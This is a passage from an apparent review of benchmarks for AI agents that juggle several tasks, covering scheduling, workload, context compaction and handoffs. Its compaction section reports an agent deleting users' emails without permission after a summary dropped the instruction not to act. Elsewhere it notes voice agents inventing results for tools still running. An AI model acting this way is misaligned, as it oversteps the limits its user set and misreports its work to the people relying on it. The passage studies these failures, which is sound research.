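When GPT-4o had only the method, it applied it correctly to its own wrong data and recommended the wrong strategy. It still scored 0.85 because most checkpoints didn't depend on the final answer. Partial credit can therefore hide how an error in one step affects later ones. Scores can also understate a capable agent's ability when the tasks form a strict chain.

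### Dependencies inside one task

In business software, an action often needs an identifier that only an earlier action can supply. *EnterpriseOps-Gym* (Malay, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,150 tasks of this kind for customer service, human resources, IT support and other office functions. In one, the agent must email a customer about a support case. The case record doesn't include an email address, so the agent has to find the case's contact, then that contact's user account, and then the address.

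Experts wrote database queries that check the final state after each task. Claude Opus 4.5 completed 37.4% of the tasks, the most of any model tested in March 2026. Agents repeatedly skipped lookups. For example, an agent asked to create a topic under a certain category didn't retrieve the list of categories and created a topic that belonged to none. Agents also changed records without taking the follow-up steps that company policy required.

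Longer tasks had lower success rates. For the commercial models, the average fell from about 35% on tasks with four steps to just under 20% on tasks with 16. If every step carried the same independent risk of failure, the average for 16 steps would have been only 0.35⁴ = 1.5%. Much of the difficulty must therefore come from something other than the number of steps, such as a policy that the agent either understands or doesn't.

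Experiments with plans support this. The table shows the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.5 completed in three of the hardest areas:

| Set-up | Customer service | IT support | Human resources |
|---|---|---|---|
| No separate plan | 16.7% | 17.6% | 21.6% |
| Plan written by the model | 27.4% | 22.2% | 30.4% |
| Model's plan, with a separate agent for each subtask | 16.2% | 20.0% | 18.5% |
| Plan written by a human expert | 55.7% | 33.3% | 56.5% |

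Dividing the work among several agents cancelled all of the benefit of planning in customer service and human resources, and about half of it in IT support. Malay and colleagues attribute this to the strong dependencies between steps. This is plausible, since an agent that sees only its own subtask may not know what an earlier agent created, but they didn't compare tasks with many dependencies to tasks with few. The human plans don't isolate the effect of dependencies either, because they explain the company's policies as well as the order of the steps.

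When tasks involve files, the difficulty is finding which documents belong together. *Workspace-Bench 1.0* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) includes 388 tasks and five workers' file collections, created for the benchmark and containing 20,476 files in total. For each task, annotators drew a graph of the files the agent needs and the links between them, averaging 5.1 links per task. A link may show, for instance, that one report is a later version of another.

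Tang and colleagues scored the finished work and also how well agents identified the files and the links between them. Agents did clearly better on files, and the researchers conclude that relations are harder to understand than files are to find. Part of this gap arises because identifying a link requires finding two files. An agent that finds each file with a probability of 0.8 will find both only about 64% of the time, even if it understands every relation. Also, a language model, rather than the agent, draws the graph of files and links from the log of the agent's actions, so an agent may score low because it understood a link but left no trace of it in the log.

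The best combination of model and harness met nearly 60% of the grading criteria on a 100-task subset. Human experts, who could use agents, met 80.7%. Scores were lower on harder tasks, but the paper gives 57.6% for easy tasks and 40.5% for hard ones in its introduction, and 51.4% and 35.7% in its results. These figures don't measure the effect of having more links, because the annotators labelled tasks as hard if they involved mixed file types or tracing versions.

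Workspace-Bench restores the original files after every task. An agent that overwrites last month's report loses points for that task, but the report is intact when the next task starts. The graphs in Workspace-Bench, like the lookups in EnterpriseOps-Gym, therefore describe dependencies within a task, not between tasks. An agent could do well on both benchmarks and still carry an error from one task into another, such as from an audit into a budget based on it.

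### When one task changes another's starting point

AutoBuddy-Bench lets changes carry over from one task to the next, so tasks can share records. However, the software calculates the answer key before the agent starts.

The two invoice requests described earlier, one for large unsent invoices and one for past-due ones, can both cover the same invoice, such as an unsent one for 2,000 that is past due. Once the agent sends it for the first request, it is no longer unsent, so an answer key that still lists it as an invoice to send for the second request is out of date.

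Chen and colleagues therefore exclude a task if the agent fails it and the starting records no longer support the answer key. This is fairer than marking the agent down for acting on the current records, but it also removes the cases that would show whether an agent can handle shared records. A careful agent would notice that the invoice had already been sent and leave it alone, while a careless one might send it again. If both fail the check against the outdated key, the benchmark excludes the task for both.

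The rule may also favour agents that act over agents that ask. If an agent sends the first batch and fails the second request, that failure can be excluded. If it stops to ask which request applies, it changes nothing, so both tasks remain valid and score zero. Agents ended 28.9% of attempts at business-system tasks by stopping to ask or reporting a block, often because they read two requests about the same account as conflicting rules. The effect on the overall ranking is probably small, since each run has at most seven exclusions.

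Ordinary code calculates the correct results, so the tester could improve the answer key by running that code again just before each task, using the records as the agent has left them. The agent that had already sent the invoice would then get credit for not sending it twice. This would measure whether the agent did each task correctly given the records it started with, so an early mistake would no longer count against later work. To catch the early mistake itself, the tester would also have to compare the account at the end of the day with the state it should be in after both requests.

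## Competing deadlines, changing priorities and heavier workloads

A dependency graph shows the orders in which tasks can be done. If there are several, the agent has to choose one, and a poor choice can make a task late even if the agent does every task correctly.

### When to switch

Suppose that at 9:00 an agent starts task A, which takes three hours and is due at 13:00. At 10:00 the agent receives task B, which takes one hour and is due at 11:00.

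| Plan | A finished | B finished | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch to B at 10:00, then return to A | 13:00 | 11:00 | Both on time |
| Finish A first | 12:00 | 13:00 | B two hours late |
| Switch, but lose half an hour resuming A | 13:30 | 11:00 | A half an hour late |

Switching works only because B takes exactly one hour and A has one hour to spare. If resuming A took an extra half hour, no order would meet both deadlines. A second urgent request at 11:00 would also make A late.

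Under earliest-deadline-first, a standard rule for such choices, the worker always does the task due soonest. *When Do LLM Agents Help?* (2026) lists it among the rules that rank waiting tasks by simple features. If one worker does everything and switching takes no time, the rule meets all the deadlines whenever any schedule can. But it ignores the time needed to resume an interrupted task, so the worker would switch to B in either case.

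Whether switching is still right when it makes A late depends on how the tester counts lateness. By the number of missed deadlines, switching and finishing A first are equally bad. *LLM-Based Exogenous World Modeling for Dynamic Scheduling* (2026) describes a widely used alternative, total weighted tardiness, which charges nothing until a task's deadline and a growing penalty afterwards:

Σ w_i × max(0, C_i − d_i),

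where C_i is the time at which task i is finished, d_i its deadline and w_i its importance. Switching costs 0.5 × w_A and finishing A first costs 2 × w_B, so switching is better unless A is more than four times as important as B. Some lateness doesn't fit a penalty that grows by the hour. In a laboratory, as *Late but Valuable* (2026) points out, a late answer can waste a sample.

### Choosing the next job

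*DynaSchedBench* (Cao, Yuan and Liu, 2026) tested such choices separately from the work itself. It simulates a factory in which each job is a series of operations on different machines. Jobs arrive and machines break down while the factory runs, and priorities and due dates can also change. At each decision, the model reads a description of the current state and picks one of the permitted moves. It doesn't have to carry out the jobs or remember how far each has progressed.

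Ten models scheduled 70 of these factories. On average, they finished all the work between 1.0% and 1.9% later than the best schedule found for each factory. Of 24 fixed rules, the best finished 1.1% later, the median 1.9% and the worst 51.5%. The difference between the best model, Qwen3-8B, and the best rule was well within what chance could produce. The models therefore avoided very bad schedules, but a rule that takes a few lines of code did about as well. Most of the ten were small or inexpensive models, such as Claude 4.5 Haiku and GPT-5 Mini, so stronger ones may do better.

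Cao and colleagues also report an "observability paradox", in which more information made the schedules worse. One model's schedules averaged 0.65% above the best schedule when it had summary statistics about the factory, and 1.66% above when it also had details of the factory's structure. But the standard error of the second figure is about one percentage point, as large as the difference. The medians were close, at 0.25% and 0.35%, so a few bad schedules probably produced most of the gap.

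The larger problem for judging deadlines is that the score is the time when the last job ends. In the example, all the work ends at 13:00 whether the agent switches to B or finishes A first, so both plans get the same score. If the half hour needed to resume A is included, the plan that makes B two hours late would even score better. The experiment shows that models can keep a factory busy, but it provides little evidence about whether they meet urgent deadlines.

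### Estimating how long the work will take

At 10:00, an agent can recognise that it has time for B only if it knows that A needs two more hours. In *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, Garikaparthi (2026) used 68 tasks to test how well four families of models estimate how long their work will take. Before starting a task, the models predicted that it would take four to seven times as long as it did. With an error of that size, an agent might expect the rest of A to take ten hours and conclude that no plan would meet A's deadline.

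Models also often misjudged which of two tasks was shorter, which would not happen if they overestimated every task by the same factor. GPT-5 was right only 18% of the time on pairs chosen so that the task that looked harder was the quicker one.

Newer agents differ widely in how well they control their own working time. *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) added an instruction to 222 tasks from 18 benchmarks, telling agents to work for a full stated period of between about a minute and 60 hours. GPT-6 Astra typically missed the requested time by a factor of 1.2, GPT-5.6 Sol by 1.8 and Claude Fable 5.1 by 2.9. When the requested time for the same task was 16 times as long, Astra worked 12.1 times as long and Fable only 1.9 times. Time forecasts made before the work were still mostly too high.

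Fable seems to take roughly as long as the task needs, even if it finishes early, which is often what a user with a deadline wants. Its behaviour on the shortest requests is more worrying, because it overran 79% of the time, typically taking 1.8 times as long as requested. But it was told to fill a period, and an agent told to finish by a deadline might behave differently. Filling the period isn't always useful either, because in 14 of the 158 Astra runs that Ofengenden and Andriushchenko could classify, the agent appeared to finish and then waited.

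Showing agents the time helps, but may not be enough. In the negotiations in *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), agents that heard the time limit only at the start reached agreement least often. Agents that saw the remaining seconds did better, and agents that received a reminder of urgency each turn, without numbers, did better still. Agents apparently had difficulty using the number of seconds left to decide to concede sooner. Trainee-Bench's agents see the current time in every tool result, but must still adjust their work to it.

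### Moving one task to the front

A manager may also change which task comes first. He et al. tested a small version of this with the five voice agents described earlier. The user makes five requests, and the tools that answer them take between 5 and 60 seconds. In half of the runs, while waiting, the user asks to hear a particular result first. The runs with and without this request use the same 20 scenarios.

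| Voice agent | All results reported, no change | All results reported, after the change | Requested result came first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Live 1.0 | 90% | 85% | 80% |
| Realtime 1.5 | 85% | 80% | 95% |
| Realtime 2 | 85% | 75% | 10% |
| Grok Voice 3.0 | 80% | 60% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.8 Live | 60% | 40% | 75% |

The average share of runs with a complete report fell from 80% to 68%. Following the new priority and completing the old requests were largely separate abilities. Realtime 2 almost always ignored the priority but usually reported everything, whereas Gemini 3.8 Live usually followed it and then left results out. Grok and Gemini sometimes invented results for tools that were still running.

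Other changes also lowered the rate, to 59% when the user added a sixth request and to 74% when the user withdrew one. The change in the number of results explains little of this drop. If an agent reports all five results 80% of the time and misses are independent, it should report all six 0.8^(6/5) = 77% of the time and all four 84% of the time.

Each agent had only 20 cases per version, so one case accounts for five percentage points. The change also affected only the order in which results were reported. Four of the five agents started all the tools at once, so no tool had to wait for another, and giving one result priority took no time away from the others. In the invented day, the equivalent would be asking to hear the audit's total before the list of missing receipts.

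### From two tasks to six in a day

Days in Trainee-Bench have two to six tasks, so the benchmark can show whether agents do worse on busier days. In the text of *The Agent's First Day*, Gemini-3-Flash is the best model, with 35% of tasks completed, but the results table lists GLM-5 at 45%. The text mentions seven models but the table has ten, so the last three (GLM-5, MiniMax-M2.5 at 27% and DeepSeek-R1 at 13%) were probably added late.

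The paper attributes Gemini-3-Flash's success partly to thoroughness, since the model averaged 232 tool calls per day, far more than any other. The extra results weaken this conclusion because GLM-5 did better with an average of 79.

Results by number of tasks are available for the original seven models:

| Model | Overall | 2 tasks | 3 tasks | 4 tasks | 5 tasks | 6 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
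| Gemini-3-Flash | 35% | 50% | 47% | 48% | 36% | 36% |
| Claude-4-Sonnet | 23% | 25% | 17% | 35% | 20% | 24% |
| GPT-5.1 | 23% | 20% | 23% | 35% | 23% | 21% |
| Grok-4 | 20% | 40% | 20% | 25% | 24% | 16% |
| Qwen3-VL | 14% | 20% | 17% | 20% | 12% | 14% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 40% | 10% | 13% | 15% | 14% |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 4% | 0% | 3% | 3% | 5% | 3% |

Gemini-3-Flash's overall rate should be the average of five rates but is lower than all of them, which is impossible if they come from the same runs. The workload figures imply an overall rate of a little over 40%, which would still put the model behind GLM-5.

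*The Agent's First Day* finds a clear downward trend for Gemini-3-Flash, Grok-4 and GPT-4o, and none for Claude-4-Sonnet and GPT-5.1, which both did best with four tasks. But the samples are small. Fifty days spread over five workloads give about ten days for each, and so about 20 tasks in the two-task days and 60 in the six-task days. The standard error of a success rate p measured on n tasks is

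√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n),

which is 11 points for Gemini-3-Flash with two tasks and 6 points with six. For the difference between them it is 13 points, almost as much as the 14-point fall. A 95% interval runs from a fall of 39 points to a rise of 11. Even this treats the tasks in a day as independent, which they may not be.

The falls for Grok-4 (24 points) and GPT-4o (26 points) are about twice their standard errors, so they are harder to attribute to chance, although picking out the largest falls among seven models exaggerates the effect. GPT-4o's whole decline came between two tasks and three. A steadily growing workload would more likely produce a gradual fall, whereas a few easy tasks in the two-task days could produce a sudden one. The generator draws each day's tasks separately, so the fuller days contain different tasks as well as more of them. Running the same two tasks alone and then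 with four others would avoid comparing different tasks.

### Hard tasks and missing information

Task difficulty made a bigger difference than the number of tasks. Grok-4 completed 34% of the tasks that *The Agent's First Day* labels easy and 7% of the hard ones. Claude-4-Sonnet fell from 37% to 8%, and Gemini-3-Flash from 46% to 32%. Agents unsurprisingly did worse on hard tasks, since the labels partly reflect how many steps and tool calls tasks needed. More of the information that an agent needs is also hidden in hard tasks.

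To see how much the hidden information mattered, the researchers gave GPT-4o increasingly detailed hints on a selection of hard tasks. Its average checkpoint score rose from 0.24 to 0.83. When it instead learned from its own earlier attempts, the score rose by only 0.04.

One of these tasks was to plan a team event by choosing a date when everyone was available and a route between suitable places. Without help, GPT-4o chose an invalid date, which ruined the whole plan, and scored 0.17. Given the valid dates and the right files, it scored 0.72. Adding advice on how to use the map data, and then a complete strategy for finding the best plan, did not improve the score further because the model still made calculation errors.

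Most of the gain in this task came from information that the agent should have found itself, so poor exploration is probably a major cause of failure. But it doesn't explain the whole rise from 0.24 to 0.83. In the advertising task described earlier, the most helpful hint gave the correct method for choosing channels, which an agent could fail to recognise even after searching every folder.

These failures would occur even on a day with just one task, so a low score on a crowded day isn't evidence that the crowding caused it. The failures also came from GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and a newer agent might find the valid dates without help.

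### Twelve tasks or forty-six in one session

Jaye, Kumankumah and colleagues (2026), in *CORPGEN*, gave agents many more than six tasks at once. They mainly wanted to test a planning and memory system for office agents, but they first measured how agents without it cope with more work. They took 46 office tasks from OSWorld, a benchmark that normally runs each task separately, and combined 12 to 46 of them into one long instruction. A session could last up to six hours.

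The test covered three agents that operate a computer through its screen: UFO2, OpenAI's computer-use-preview, and a version of computer-use-preview with a planning layer.

| Tasks in the session | Minutes available per task | UFO2 | computer-use-preview | With planning layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 12 | 30 | 8.3% | 16.7% | 25.0% |
| about 23 | 16 | 8.7% | 13.0% | 17.4% |
| about 35 | 10 | 4.3% | 11.4% | 12.9% |
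| 46 | 8 | 4.3% | 8.7% | 14.1% |

Jaye and colleagues call this "catastrophic" degradation, but the percentages for computer-use-preview correspond to about 2 tasks out of 12, 3 out of 23, 4 out of 35 and 4 out of 46. The agent completed more tasks in the larger sessions, but a smaller share of them. The difference between 2 out of 12 and 4 out of 46 could easily be due to chance.

Another pair of results in the paper shows how much such small numbers can vary. Jaye and colleagues give two tables of UFO2's results on all 46 tasks grouped by application, with Excel tasks in one session, Word tasks in another, and so on. UFO2 completed two tasks according to one table and five according to the other. That difference is larger than the change from one completed task to two when the number of tasks rose from 12 to 46.

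All three agents did worse with more tasks, so there may well be a real effect, but the experiment can't identify its cause because adding tasks also made the instruction and the history longer and left less time for each task. An agent that needed 90 minutes for each success would complete four tasks in six hours, however many were waiting. Its success rate would fall from 33% with 12 tasks to 9% with 46, even if it never confused one task with another.

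Jaye and colleagues attribute the decline to four problems: an overfull context window, mixing up tasks, dependencies between tasks, and the effort of repeatedly deciding what to do next. They didn't vary any of these separately. OSWorld's tasks were written as separate assignments, and combining them doesn't make one depend on another's result. The agent also has the whole list from the beginning, so no new request forces it to change its priorities. They could have tested the effect of dependencies, for instance, by comparing 20 linked tasks with 20 unlinked ones of similar difficulty and length.

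*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested the effects of item count and text length separately, on much simpler work. Models received up to 2,000 items at once, such as film reviews, and had to give a total, such as the number of positive ones. The tests used only items that all the models had handled correctly one at a time. More than doubling the length of each item with irrelevant sentences hardly changed success rates. Success rates fell as the number of items increased, and no model exceeded 40% with 1,000 items or more.

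This suggests that longer text alone may not explain a decline like the one in *CORPGEN*, though the models had no tools and the padding was easy to ignore. The fall also doesn't show that models got worse at each item. A total is right only if there are no errors or they cancel out, and a model that judges each review correctly 99.9% of the time would get all 1,000 right in 0.999^1000 = 37% of attempts. Office tasks have separate scores, so failing one doesn't make the other 45 count as failures.

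### The same tasks alone and in a queue

*CORPGEN* doesn't report how the agents do when each of the 46 tasks has a session to itself. *AOS-Bench* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on command-line jobs, such as building software or processing data, both in isolation and in a shared session where new jobs arrived while the agent was working. There were usually three runs of each kind. The lighter sessions had ten jobs arriving over 20 minutes and a 150-minute limit, while the heavier ones had 20 jobs arriving over an hour and a four-hour limit. The agent could start helper agents and run several jobs in parallel, but they all had to share four processor cores and 8 GiB of memory.

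| Model | 10 jobs, alone | 10 jobs, shared session | 20 jobs, alone | 20 jobs, shared session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 81.5% | 79.7% | 75.5% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 85.3% | 70.9% | 71.0% | 52.9% |
| Kimi K3 | 74.3% | 68.1% | 65.3% | 46.0% |
| GLM-5.3 | 74.9% | 53.9% | 60.1% | 44.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 79.5% | 54.4% | 58.1% | 35.4% |

Scores are averages and include partial credit. All five agents scored lower in the shared sessions. With 20 jobs, they lost 13 to 23 points. With ten, they lost 2 to 25 points, though the losses for Opus and Kimi were small enough that they could be due to chance. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 scored almost the same when they did the ten jobs separately, but were 14 points apart when the jobs arrived together.

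Agents lost points mostly on work they never took on or never finished. In the heavier sessions, DeepSeek-V4-Pro left 48% of the jobs untouched and GLM-5.3 left 25%, because both ended up doing one job at a time. Opus took on every job. At most 1.3 points of the loss came from jobs that an agent completed normally.

As in *CORPGEN*, part of the loss comes from a shortage of time. GLM-5.3 needed 722 minutes to do the 20 jobs separately, three times the limit of the shared session. But time doesn't explain every loss. GPT-5.6 Sol lost 18 points even though its separate runs took only 246 minutes in total and it ended the shared sessions after an average of 174 minutes, with more than an hour left.

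Zhu and colleagues then changed how GLM-5.3 took on work. Doing one job at a time gave the lowest scores, 39.5% with ten jobs and 28.6% with 20. A fixed rule of two jobs at a time scored 56.6% and 42.8%, about as well as letting the agent decide (53.9% and 44.4%). A simple rule also did roughly as well as the model's own judgement in the simulated factory. Advice on managing resources and taking on jobs raised the agent's score to 60.2% with ten jobs but lowered it to 39.2% with 20, even though the agent took on more jobs.

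Taking on too much can lower an agent's score as much as taking on too little. When all 20 jobs arrived at once, GLM-5.3's score fell from 44.4% to 29.9%, and it went over the memory limit in 7 of 15 sessions instead of 2. Some of this loss comes from the scoring rule, which gave no credit to jobs that finished after an overrun, though the computer didn't enforce the limit and let them finish.

*AOS-Bench* measures the effect of a full queue more directly than *CORPGEN* because it compares the same job under different workloads. But it doesn't test whether agents choose the right job, because no job has a deadline or a higher priority than another, and the agent receives them in order of arrival. In the example at the start of this section, the agent would have no reason to interrupt A for B.

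How an agent handles a queue can also change from one run to the next. In a trial where the same 30 jobs arrived at the same times in each run, Kimi K3 finished all 30 in its first and third runs but 6 in its second, when it worked on only one job at a time. A tester who ran the trial once might have placed Kimi level with Opus, which finished 88 of its 90 jobs over three runs, or with GLM-5.3, which finished 11.

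## How memory and context management affect resumption

When the agent returns to the audit at 10:30, it can work only from the files and the text the harness puts in its context window. That text may be the whole morning's history, a summary of it, or a selection from it. A developer can change what the harness supplies without changing the model, and doing so may avoid part of the loss from switching tasks.

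### How a shared history causes errors

Harnesses usually keep one history for a whole session. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) points out that every model call then includes the history of all earlier subtasks, even those the current step doesn't depend on. Longer sessions also mix more separate threads of work. Sessions under 25,000 tokens averaged 1.3 calls at each level of their dependency graph, while those over 100,000 averaged 2.7.

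Compaction shortens this history but can remove an instruction that still applies. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, asked an agent to suggest which emails to delete and told it not to act until the user said so. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. After compaction, it received a scripted message to continue, which gave no permission to delete anything, and it deleted emails in 30 sessions.

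Only 25 of the 100 summaries kept the instruction. The agent deleted emails in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary left the instruction out, and in 2 of the 25 where the summary kept it. Repeating the instruction straight after compaction lowered the number of sessions with deletions from 30 to 13. The summaries may explain some of the remaining cases. In one session, the summary described the job as deleting promotional emails, when the user had asked only for suggestions.

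Information lost in context summaries adds up over a long job. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents a program to rebuild and three rules against cheating, such as not using the internet. On average, the first summary left out about one rule and the tenth about two, although the harness had asked the model to keep the user's constraints. Each new summary starts from the previous one, so a lost rule doesn't come back. The losses varied widely by model. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 left out an average of 0.5 rules, and those by GPT-5.3-Codex left out 2.7.

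Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions, in which users had given 269 instructions before a compaction. The next summary kept 81% of them. Wang and colleagues found a much lower figure, 17%, probably because they mostly tested smaller models and inserted instructions into long histories that had little to do with them. In the real sessions, the kind of instruction mattered a lot:

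| Kind of instruction | Missing from the next summary |
|---|---|
| What to build | 6% |
| How to work | 36% |
| What to leave out or not touch | 37% |

The 11:30 message tells the agent to leave out travel payments, so a summary is more likely to omit that instruction than the original request for an audit. An office agent could find the message again in its inbox, but only if something prompted it to look.

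Ordinary benchmarks can hide the damage from compaction. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same whether compaction happened early and often or late and rarely. Salle and colleagues explain that the goal in these tests never changes and agents can reread their own files, so they recover most of what a summary leaves out. Agents are less protected from this loss in a working day when managers add requirements by message.

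*Self-Compacting Language Model Agents* (2026) notes that compaction at regular intervals often falls in the middle of a subgoal and erases information that the model still needs. Few harnesses would detect the loss. Of the coding agents compared in *Inside the Scaffold* (2026), only Gemini CLI checks its own summaries.

Keeping the whole history creates a different risk, because details of one task can get into another. In the Moto session described earlier, GPT-5.6 Sol made the right repair but then treated the other four tasks as part of what it had to hand in.

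An instruction from one task can carry over to another in the same way. *Context as a Resource* (Tian, Hu and Du, 2026) describes sessions in which a user asks a side question during a coding job and tells the agent not to modify the code. The agent then applies this instruction to the coding job and doesn't make changes that the job needs. In a single long session, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash succeeded on 74.5% of ordinary coding episodes and 33.3% of episodes with such side requests. The size of the effect is uncertain because these were different episodes and the lower figure probably represents 4 successes in 12.

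The Click session shows that an agent can also be wrong about its own progress. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash concluded early on that the code already met the first request and never rechecked this. A perfect copy of the history would have preserved the mistake.

### Rebuilding the history of one task

Chang and colleagues wrote an add-on for the coding harness OpenCode that assembles a new context whenever a request arrives:

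C_t = Assemble(q_t, Route(H_t, Z_t), M_t).

Here q_t is the new request, H_t the history so far, Z_t the task or tasks that the request belongs to, and M_t the stored records of those tasks. Only the text sent to the model changes, while the stored conversation and the files stay as they are.

The add-on first works out Z_t. In a separate call, a model compares the request's goal, and any folders or code the request mentions, with a list of known tasks and with earlier user messages. The model then assigns the request to one or more of these tasks or opens a new one.

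The add-on then selects the history. It keeps each user request together with the actions and tool results that followed, so that a result never appears without its cause. The model receives these groups for the current task and related tasks, along with shared instructions and anything the add-on could not assign to a task. If the add-on's confidence in the assignment is below 0.8, it sends the full history, because a wrong selection could leave out a requirement the agent needs.

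Finally, the add-on supplies a short record of the task, which another model call updates as work proceeds. For the audit, the record at 11:30 might look like this:

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Goal | Match 300 payments to receipts, list those without one, report the total |
| Constraints | Follow the handbook's definition of a valid receipt; leave out travel |
| Progress | Payments 1 to 140 checked, nine without receipts |
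| Pending work | Remove travel from the first 140; check the rest; correct the draft budget |
| Uncertain | Whether taxi receipts count as travel |

The record separates what the user required, what tool results showed and what the agent only stated. In a case like Click, copying the agent's statement that the first request was complete into the record would make the error harder to find. Marking the statement as untested would give the agent a reason to check it.

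Chang and colleagues don't report whether the Click session would have succeeded with the add-on. The add-on could not have helped in the Moto session, which ran in a different harness, Codex.

Wang and colleagues tested a simpler record that contains only the user's lasting instructions. A small model copies these instructions from the user's messages, and the harness attaches the list to each summary. The list contained 90% to 95% of the instructions, depending on the type of session, while the summaries alone contained 1% to 12%. Models had to choose between two ways of proceeding, one of which broke an instruction. They chose correctly about 54% of the time with the summary alone, barely better than guessing, and 93% to 96% of the time with the list. In an office, instructions that a manager has withdrawn would also have to be removed from the list.

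### What selection and the record each added

Chang and colleagues ran two models on all 200 coding tasks with history selection alone and with selection plus the record:

| Set-up | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, uninterrupted | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, switched | GLM-5.3, uninterrupted | GLM-5.3, switched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCode as supplied | 46.5% | 31.5% | 49.0% | 43.0% |
| With history selection | 45.5% | 42.5% | 49.5% | 46.5% |
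| With selection and record | 46.0% | 47.0% | 49.5% | 48.5% |

With both parts of the add-on, DeepSeek did about as well in switched sessions as in uninterrupted ones, and GLM-5.3 came within one point of its uninterrupted score. The uninterrupted scores never changed by more than a point, so the add-on apparently removed a difficulty that arises when several tasks share a conversation, rather than making the models better programmers in general.

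Both models gained most on tasks whose interruptions involved distant parts of the project. DeepSeek's switched score rose from 29% to 48% on these tasks and from 34% to 46% on those with nearby interruptions. Distant interruptions had done more harm to begin with, so this pattern is consistent with unrelated history causing the harm.

The evidence for the record is weaker than the evidence for the add-on as a whole. When the record was added to history selection, DeepSeek completed nine more tasks and GLM-5.3 completed four more. Each task ran only once in each set-up, so a gain of four tasks out of 200 could easily be chance.

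Some of the gain from history selection may come from a change in how OpenCode compacts the conversation. During compaction, both versions of the add-on tell the model to preserve the requirements and unfinished work of every task, including suspended ones. Chang and colleagues didn't test this instruction by itself. A developer might get part of the 11-point gain for DeepSeek just by adding it to the compaction prompt.

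Switch-SWE also makes the first step easy because every message names the folder to work in, so the add-on rarely has to guess which task the user means. Office messages are often vaguer. Jaye and colleagues give the example of a request to update "the Q4 spreadsheet" when an agent is working on both a sales report and an engineering report. The 11:30 message about travel affects both the audit and the budget plan. If an add-on assigned it only to the audit, the agent would not see it when writing the plan.

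### Resuming from saved state or inherited work

If a session ends completely, the agent that continues may have no access to the earlier conversation. *ContinuityBench* adapts existing benchmarks to test this situation. It runs each task without interruption, then with stops at controlled points, after which an agent resumes from the live state of the environment. The resuming agent receives either no account of the earlier work, a structured summary of it, or that summary plus the full list of actions.

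With GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash on three benchmarks, interruption lowered average success from 41.7% to 28.0%. Agents given only the summary did better than agents given the summary and the full list in 11 of 18 settings. This suggests that providing everything doesn't reliably undo the effects of interruption. It doesn't show that less information is better, because a result at least this favourable to the summary would occur about a quarter of the time if the two were equally good. In some runs, the richer history influenced the agent too strongly.

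*Handoff Debt* (KC and Budathoki, 2026) examines how much work an agent repeats when it takes over an unfinished job. A Qwen model started 75 programming tasks, and the researchers stopped it at up to three points in each, such as after its first change to the code or its first test result, which produced 181 unfinished jobs. Three models then continued each job from identical files, with four different amounts of information about the earlier work.

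Each cell below gives the share of jobs solved, followed by the median number of actions and tool results that the second agent needed:

| Model taking over | Files only | With the full log | With a free-form summary | With structured notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 46.4%, 99 | 52.5%, 41 | 51.4%, 53 | 50.8%, 55 |
| Gemma | 42.5%, 49 | 49.2%, 21 | 44.2%, 33 | 43.6%, 39 |
| Devstral | 34.3%, 175 | 49.2%, 73 | 43.6%, 123 | 44.8%, 125 |

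Any account of the earlier work saved agents a lot of effort. An agent with only the files could see that the code had changed but not why, so it inspected the changes again and reran tests. The full log saved the most steps, although it made the opening prompt about nine times as long as the notes did. It still roughly halved the total text the models processed, because they needed fewer steps afterwards.

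The gains in solved jobs were smaller. Only Devstral clearly benefited from a summary or structured notes. The improvements for Qwen and Gemma were small enough to be due to chance.

Most of Devstral's gain from summaries came from leaving finished work alone. In 61 of the 181 jobs, the first agent had already solved the problem when the researchers stopped it. Devstral ended with a correct solution in 47 of these 61 jobs when it had only the files, and in 60 when it also had a summary. This difference of 13 jobs accounts for most of the 17 additional jobs it solved with a summary. An agent that takes over a finished audit without a note that it is finished may likewise change correct entries.

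Notes can also mislead the next agent. KC and Budathoki found that some notes left out the exact test command the agent needed, and that some agents trusted a wrong interpretation in the notes instead of checking the files. In one job from the pytest project, the structured notes didn't make clear whether the earlier tests had passed. Qwen failed with those notes but succeeded with the free-form summary and with the full log. In a job from the Sphinx project, only the structured notes led to a solution. These are single runs, so the differences may be due to chance, but they show why a fixed format doesn't guarantee useful notes.

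A handover between agents is a harsher test than returning from a meeting, because an agent in a continuous session normally keeps at least a summary of its earlier work. But it reasonably approximates a harness that opens a new session after each interruption, especially when both agents are Qwen.

The history an agent inherits may be wrong as well as incomplete. *Recovery-Bench* starts agents from the files and action histories of failed attempts. GPT-5 did comparatively poorly on command-line tasks from a clean start but much better when recovering from another agent's failed attempt. The best agent for starting a task may therefore not be the best one to take it over.

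### Layers of memory in CORPGEN

Jaye and colleagues designed CORPGEN for sessions with dozens of tasks, and it separates work more thoroughly than the Switch-SWE add-on. A main agent plans the day and assigns research or screen work to sub-agents, each with its own context. Sub-agents return only their results, which keeps the hundreds of clicks or web pages used to produce them out of the main agent's history.

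The main agent's memory has three layers. Working memory holds the current task and empties after each work cycle. Long-term memory stores plans, summaries of past actions and reflections. The third layer lets the agent search older material by similarity of meaning. At the start of each cycle, the software retrieves a few entries, favouring those that are recent, important (such as failures and changes of plan) or related to the current work.

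When the context passes 4,000 tokens, CORPGEN keeps tool calls, task status changes, plan updates and errors verbatim, and summarizes routine observations. This preserves the record of the agent's progress, but the list of things to keep doesn't explicitly include a user's instructions about how to work.

CORPGEN also stores demonstrations of successful tasks. It reduces each run to its essential actions and shows these to the agent as an example when a similar task comes up in the same application.

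Jaye and colleagues added these parts one after another to UFO2. Converted from percentages to completed tasks, the results were:

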